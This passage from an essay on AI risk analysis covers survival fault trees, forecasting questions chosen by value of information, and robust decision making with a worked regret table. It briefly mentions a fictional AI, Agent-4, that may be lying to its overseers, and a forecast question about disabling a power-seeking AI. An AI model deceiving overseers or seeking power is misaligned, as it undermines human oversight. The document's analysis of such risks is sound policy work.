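Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's confidence is unjustified and that the risk is at least about 5%. They point out that even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must also give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working to keep the risk below 5%. This shows what a confident person has to believe, but not that the belief is wrong. Someone who gives the plateaus a 96% chance needs no confidence in alignment or oversight.

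The tree has more routes than AI 2027 but only two final outcomes. "Destruction" covers extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. Survival includes both lasting success and a world in which AI systems govern humanity but leave people fairly free in their private lives. Readers therefore can't use the tree to compare policies that lead to different kinds of survival, such as the authoritarian and muddled outcomes in the earlier example.

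### How errors and omissions change the total

Small errors can grow along a branch because the formula multiplies the layers' failure probabilities. Suppose each of four layers has a 50% chance of working. An analyst who is 10 percentage points too pessimistic about every layer will put the risk at 13% instead of 6.25%, and one who is 10 points too optimistic will put it at 2.6%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but an analyst who is too pessimistic about one layer may well be too pessimistic about the others.

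The strong optimist and the pessimist differ ninefold on each layer and 6,561-fold on the risk of destruction. The paper describes the larger figure as a gap in the chance of survival, but those chances (99.99% and 34%) differ only about threefold. It also mistakenly puts the risk of destruction at 24–81%, instead of 32–81%, for someone who thinks each layer has a 5–25% chance of working.

A more serious mistake is to treat the layers as independent. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and each layer has a 20% chance of failing in a careful world and an 80% chance in a careless one. Each layer's overall chance of failing is then 50%. The chance that all four fail is the average of 0.2⁴ and 0.8⁴, or about 21%, whereas multiplying the four 50% chances together gives 6.25% again. If a ban has already failed, the world is more likely to be careless, so oversight is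 also more likely to fail. The formula in *AI Survival Stories* allows for this by using conditional probabilities, but people filling in the numbers may forget to make them conditional.

Leaving out a route to survival makes the risk estimate too high. Cappelen and colleagues mention several routes that don't fit neatly into their four stories, including extraordinary luck, humans merging with AI, and a lasting stalemate between misaligned AIs. They say readers could add a category for other survival stories. If that category had a 20% chance of saving humanity after the four main layers failed, the moderate optimist's risk would fall from 6.25% to 5%. The fault-tree experiments described earlier suggest that most people would give such a category too little probability.

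Leaving out a route to catastrophe, by contrast, makes the risk estimate too low. Someone estimating the chance of alignment may consider only whether AI systems will have the right goals and forget gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence even though every AI obeys its owner. In the moderate optimist's tree, 12.5% of futures end with successful alignment. If people still lost their autonomy in a fifth of those, the risk would rise from 6.25% to 8.75%.

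The most useful number for choosing a policy is the risk given that policy, as Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose a campaign would raise the moderate optimist's chance of a ban from 50% to 75%. If nothing else changed, the risk would halve to about 3.1%. But if the campaign also led companies to hide their work from inspectors, and oversight's chance of working fell to 20%, the risk would be 5%. A tree makes side effects like this easier to spot if the analyst re-estimates every branch for each policy.

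### Choosing what to watch for

A tree can also help people decide which future events would be most informative about the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a method for finding such events, described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Interviewers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked each person for events, usually at three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate.

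The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters answered all of them, spending about a minute on each, which helped the researchers cut the list to about a dozen. The superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which is the amount of uncertainty an answer should remove on average. For a probability p, a standard measure of uncertainty is entropy:

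H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. A question's value is the current entropy minus the average entropy after it is answered.

Suppose someone estimates the risk of extinction at 10% (all numbers here are invented). One event has a 50% chance of happening, and would raise the estimate to 15% if it happened or lower it to 5% if it didn't. A second event has only a 1% chance of happening, but would raise the estimate to 60%. Learning whether the first event happens would remove about 4.5% of the uncertainty on average, compared with about 2.4% for the second.

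The table shows the five most informative questions in the study and the best one from popular forecasting websites, as rated by the superforecasters.

| Question | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths by 2050, with an ineffectual response? | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking, travel, the internet, housing or work by 2030? | 3.55% |
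| How will revenue from deep learning develop by 2030? | 1.68% |
| Will developers have to disable a power-seeking AI, at great cost, by 2050? | 1.59% |
| Will extinction-level pathogens be feasible by 2030? | 1.37% |
| Best website question: will a major effort to align superintelligence succeed? | 0.28% |

Among questions that would have answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from the websites. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the websites weren't set up to find questions about extinction. The numbers are also fragile, because only eight people supplied them and the high score for the question about shutting people out depended heavily on one person's answer. Even the best question would leave more than 93% of the uncertainty unresolved.

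Eleven experts who were more worried about AI also rated some of the questions. On average, they put the risk of extinction at 16.8%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. If AI systems did shut many people out of normal life by 2030, the experts' estimates would rise by a factor of about 1.9 and the superforecasters' by about 13.4. Multiplying the averages by these factors gives roughly 32% and 3.4%, so the gap between the groups would shrink from a factor of almost 70 to about ten.

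Other events would mainly change one side's views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, worried participants most wanted to know about progress on alignment, while sceptics most wanted to see whether AI helped create lethal technologies or caused demonstrable harm. A government that wants both camps to accept a slowdown after a warning sign should therefore choose a sign that both consider informative. A failed alignment test alone, for instance, might not persuade sceptics.

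The method takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggested that AI models might do some of it. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write questions whose answers should shift the odds on 293 events in a prediction market, then measured how far the market price moved when each answer became known. Questions from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 only slightly beat a baseline that used random times, and those from weaker models didn't beat it. Newer models may do better, because scores closely tracked general ability. But market prices can't show whether a question is informative about extinction in 2100, so people would still need to judge that.

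By the same reasoning, the committee in AI 2027 could have ordered researchers to question isolated copies of Agent-4, as they later do in the slowdown ending, and waited for the results before voting. Knowing whether Agent-4 was lying would have been well worth a few days' delay.

### Robust decision making

Trees need probabilities, and earlier sections described how much experts disagree about them. Robust decision making, a method RAND researchers developed, starts with the policies instead. The analyst lists the uncertain factors and varies them to produce many possible futures, then scores every policy in each one. Next, the analyst looks for the conditions under which each policy fails and for warning signs that those conditions are approaching. This often suggests a better policy, which the analyst can test in the same way. In an early application, researchers compared carbon taxes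 and subsidies for cleaner technology in more than 1,600 simulated futures and found that combining the two was the most robust choice.

A small example with invented scores shows how this works. A government can race, halt AI development, or choose verified transparency, which lets companies continue but requires them to disclose their work to inspectors. The number in brackets is the policy's regret, or how far its score falls below the best policy's score in that future.

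| Future | Racing | Halting | Verified transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, concentrated in a few companies | 20 (40) | 60 (0) | 50 (10) |
| Fast progress, spread across many companies | 10 (35) | 40 (5) | 45 (0) |
| Progress reaches a plateau | 80 (0) | 30 (50) | 70 (10) |
| Slow loss of human control | 30 (30) | 50 (10) | 60 (0) |
| **Largest regret** | **40** | **50** | **10** |

Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one in a given future. Here that policy is verified transparency, which ranks first in only two futures but is never more than 10 points worse than the best choice.

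If the government considers only the two futures with fast progress, the largest regrets are 40 for racing, 5 for halting and 10 for transparency, so halting is best by this measure. Someone who plans only for the world of AI 2027, where progress is fast in both endings, is in roughly this position. They would miss halting's weakness, because halting does badly only if progress reaches a plateau.

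Leaving out a policy can affect the decision as much as leaving out a future. If the only options are racing and halting, the largest regret across the four futures is 40 for racing and 50 for halting, so the rule favours racing. Halting does better in three of the four futures, but an unnecessary halt produces the largest regret. A vote between these two options could therefore lead a cautious official to choose racing, even though the same official would have chosen transparency if it had been offered.

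The result also depends heavily on some of the scores. If transparency scores 15 instead of 50 when progress is fast and concentrated, perhaps because a leading company can hide its work from inspectors, transparency's largest regret rises to 45. Racing then has the smallest largest regret across the four futures, at 40, even though it has the lowest average score of the three policies. The recommendation changes at a score of 20, so an analyst who couldn't say whether transparency deserved 15 or 25 would not know which policy to recommend.

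That seems a good reason not to follow the rule mechanically. A government could instead look for policies that score at least 40 in as many futures as possible. With the original scores, transparency passes in all four, halting in three and racing in one. With the lower score, transparency passes in three, the same as halting, and racing in one.

Probabilities can also help at this stage by showing what someone would have to believe to prefer another policy. With the original scores, racing has a higher expected value than transparency only if a plateau has a probability of at least 75%. Halting beats transparency only if fast, concentrated progress has a probability above about 65%, assuming the other three futures are equally likely. Two officials who disagree about the exact odds could therefore still both choose transparency.

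### Warning signs and when to act on them

The analyst can now look for signs that a policy is about to fail. For halting, the danger is a plateau, and an obvious sign would be several expensive training runs in a row that bring little improvement. But companies don't do such runs during a halt, so a government would have to judge from earlier evidence or permit some small, supervised experiments. For transparency, the danger is a company that hides its work, so signs could include unexplained electricity use or chips that inspectors can't find.

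The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of planning to the American government. It suggests that officials rethink plans that assume slow progress if AI can complete weeks-long software projects by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. It also recommends that forecasters ask how outcomes would change under different policies, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official decide what to do. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft under the direction of researchers, who checked and revised it.

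A warning sign is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. In AI 2027, seven months pass between OpenBrain's first superhuman coder and the committee's vote. In AI 2040, the two countries need about a year to build confidence in their inspections. On those timelines, a government that waited for the superhuman coder before starting inspections would be about five months late. To avoid this, it could act on an earlier sign and accept more false alarms, or train the inspectors in advance.

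### Do these tools lead to better decisions?

Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues tested part of the case for robust decision making in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. Participants recommended a way to manage a fishery, with several goals and a great deal of uncertainty. According to the project's description, the study compared tools that gave best-estimate probabilities with tools that gave alternative scenarios. People who worked with scenarios chose robust strategies more often than people who worked with forecasts.

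The two groups explored the options in similar ways, so the scenarios seem to have changed how people weighed the options more than which options they found.

A robust strategy isn't always the better choice. Suppose one fishing policy has a 95% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores 0, while another always scores 80. If those probabilities are right, the risky policy is better by 15 points on average. The safe one is better if the probabilities are unreliable or if a score of 0 means losing the fishery forever. Both conditions apply to superintelligence, where experts disagree widely and nobody can undo extinction.

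Better forecasts don't always lead to better decisions. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger 2022) uses classic examples from fisheries to show that choosing the model with the most accurate predictions can lead to worse results. Similarly, a forecaster who predicts the next AI benchmark score very well may be poor at predicting what would follow a decision to race.

The best evidence from real planning comes from *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). The researchers ran three workshops for American transport agencies that were planning roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The agencies invited company executives, government planners and other experts, and intended to use their advice.

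Each expert first gave an opinion on every investment, then read one scenario, which the researchers had assigned at random within each type of organisation. Groups with the same scenario discussed it and rated the investments. After lunch, everyone saw all three or four scenarios and discussed which investments were useful in most of them. The experts gave their opinions again after the single scenario and at the end of the day.

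Experts judged 15 possible investments at a seaport before and after working in groups, each with a single scenario, and changed 71% of their individual judgments. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of its members' changes favoured that investment, compared with 31% when the group had found it wasteful. Experts who had been completely certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgments. This suggests that someone who reads just one AI ending will drift towards policies that work in that ending, unless they already have a firm opinion.

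Seeing several scenarios didn't change the experts' average confidence. At the port, it was 81% both before and after the workshop, although 69% of judgments had changed. This result, from people who know the subject, adds to the mixed evidence on confidence from the experiments with best and worst cases.

In the third workshop, 27 experts chose among four ways of paying for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for the type of infrastructure and decide later.

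| Strategy | Before | After several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Least flexible | 65% | 50% |
| Second | 15% | 15% |
| Third | 12% | 23% |
| Most flexible | 7% | 11% |

Using several scenarios may therefore make people more willing to keep their options open, although half of the final choices still favoured fixed projects. Phadnis and colleagues could not have a control group because the agencies needed everyone's advice, so a day of discussion about robust investments might have had the same effect without any scenarios. The statistical test also made the evidence look stronger than it was by treating 351 recommendations from only 27 people as independent.

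Neither study compared two scenarios with a larger number, so they don't show that five AI endings would lead to better choices than two. The studies do suggest that people choose differently when they test a set of policies against several futures. AI 2027 instead asks readers to pick one of two futures after reading both.

### Uses in AI governance

Convergence Analysis, an AI risk research group, has reviewed attempts to apply these methods to AI. Some are very simple. The economist Anton Korinek used three scenarios that differ only in when human-level general AI arrives. Anthropic has described its strategy for three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. Combining timing and difficulty gives nine scenarios, which a small team could examine one at a time.

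The number of combinations grows quickly with more factors. Hua and Belfield studied how well European competition law would work under different kinds of AI development, using five factors with 486 combinations. They considered each factor separately to avoid analysing most of the combinations, but this can miss important interactions. A government might normally want human-level AI to arrive later, for example, but prefer it sooner if alignment turned out to be easy and AI could prevent other disasters.

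Kilian and colleagues listed 14 factors whose possible values form more than 15 million combinations. That is too many to check individually, so they asked experts which values were likely and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured the main clusters of answers. As Convergence Analysis points out, those four are only as predictive as the experts' forecasts. The clusters might also leave out an unlikely combination that would make a policy fail, so the method is better for describing expert opinion than for finding a policy's weaknesses.

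Computers could score a policy in all 15 million futures if they had a reliable model of its effects in each. Water planners have useful models of rivers and reservoirs, but nobody has a tested model of how governments and superintelligent AIs would respond to a treaty. Clarke and colleagues mapped 26 factors that could influence the risk of an AI catastrophe, each with smaller factors of its own. Convergence Analysis considers this approach fragile, because one wrong link could distort the result and the real relationships may be too complex to map.

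A large ensemble can also give a false impression of precision. The share of simulated futures in which a policy does well depends on which futures the analyst chose to include, so doing well in 75% of them doesn't mean the policy has a 75% chance of success. According to *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections*, a set of scenarios can become a proper forecast only if it covers the full uncertainty about the important factors and each scenario has a probability. Researchers can then revise those probabilities as evidence arrives. Without probabilities, an analyst should report where a policy fails rather than an overall success rate.

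Few officials will study thousands of simulations, so someone has to pick a handful to show them. That person can leave out middling or inconvenient cases, just as a storyteller can. Publishing the full set would at least let critics check the selection.

For most AI policy questions, a table about the size of the one in the regret example is probably a better use of effort than a huge model. It needs only 12 scores, and people who disagree can replace them with their own. The analyst should give a range for each score and say which changes would alter the recommendation. In the example, officials would learn that the case for transparency depends mainly on whether inspectors could catch a leading company hiding its work, which they could test before choosing a policy.
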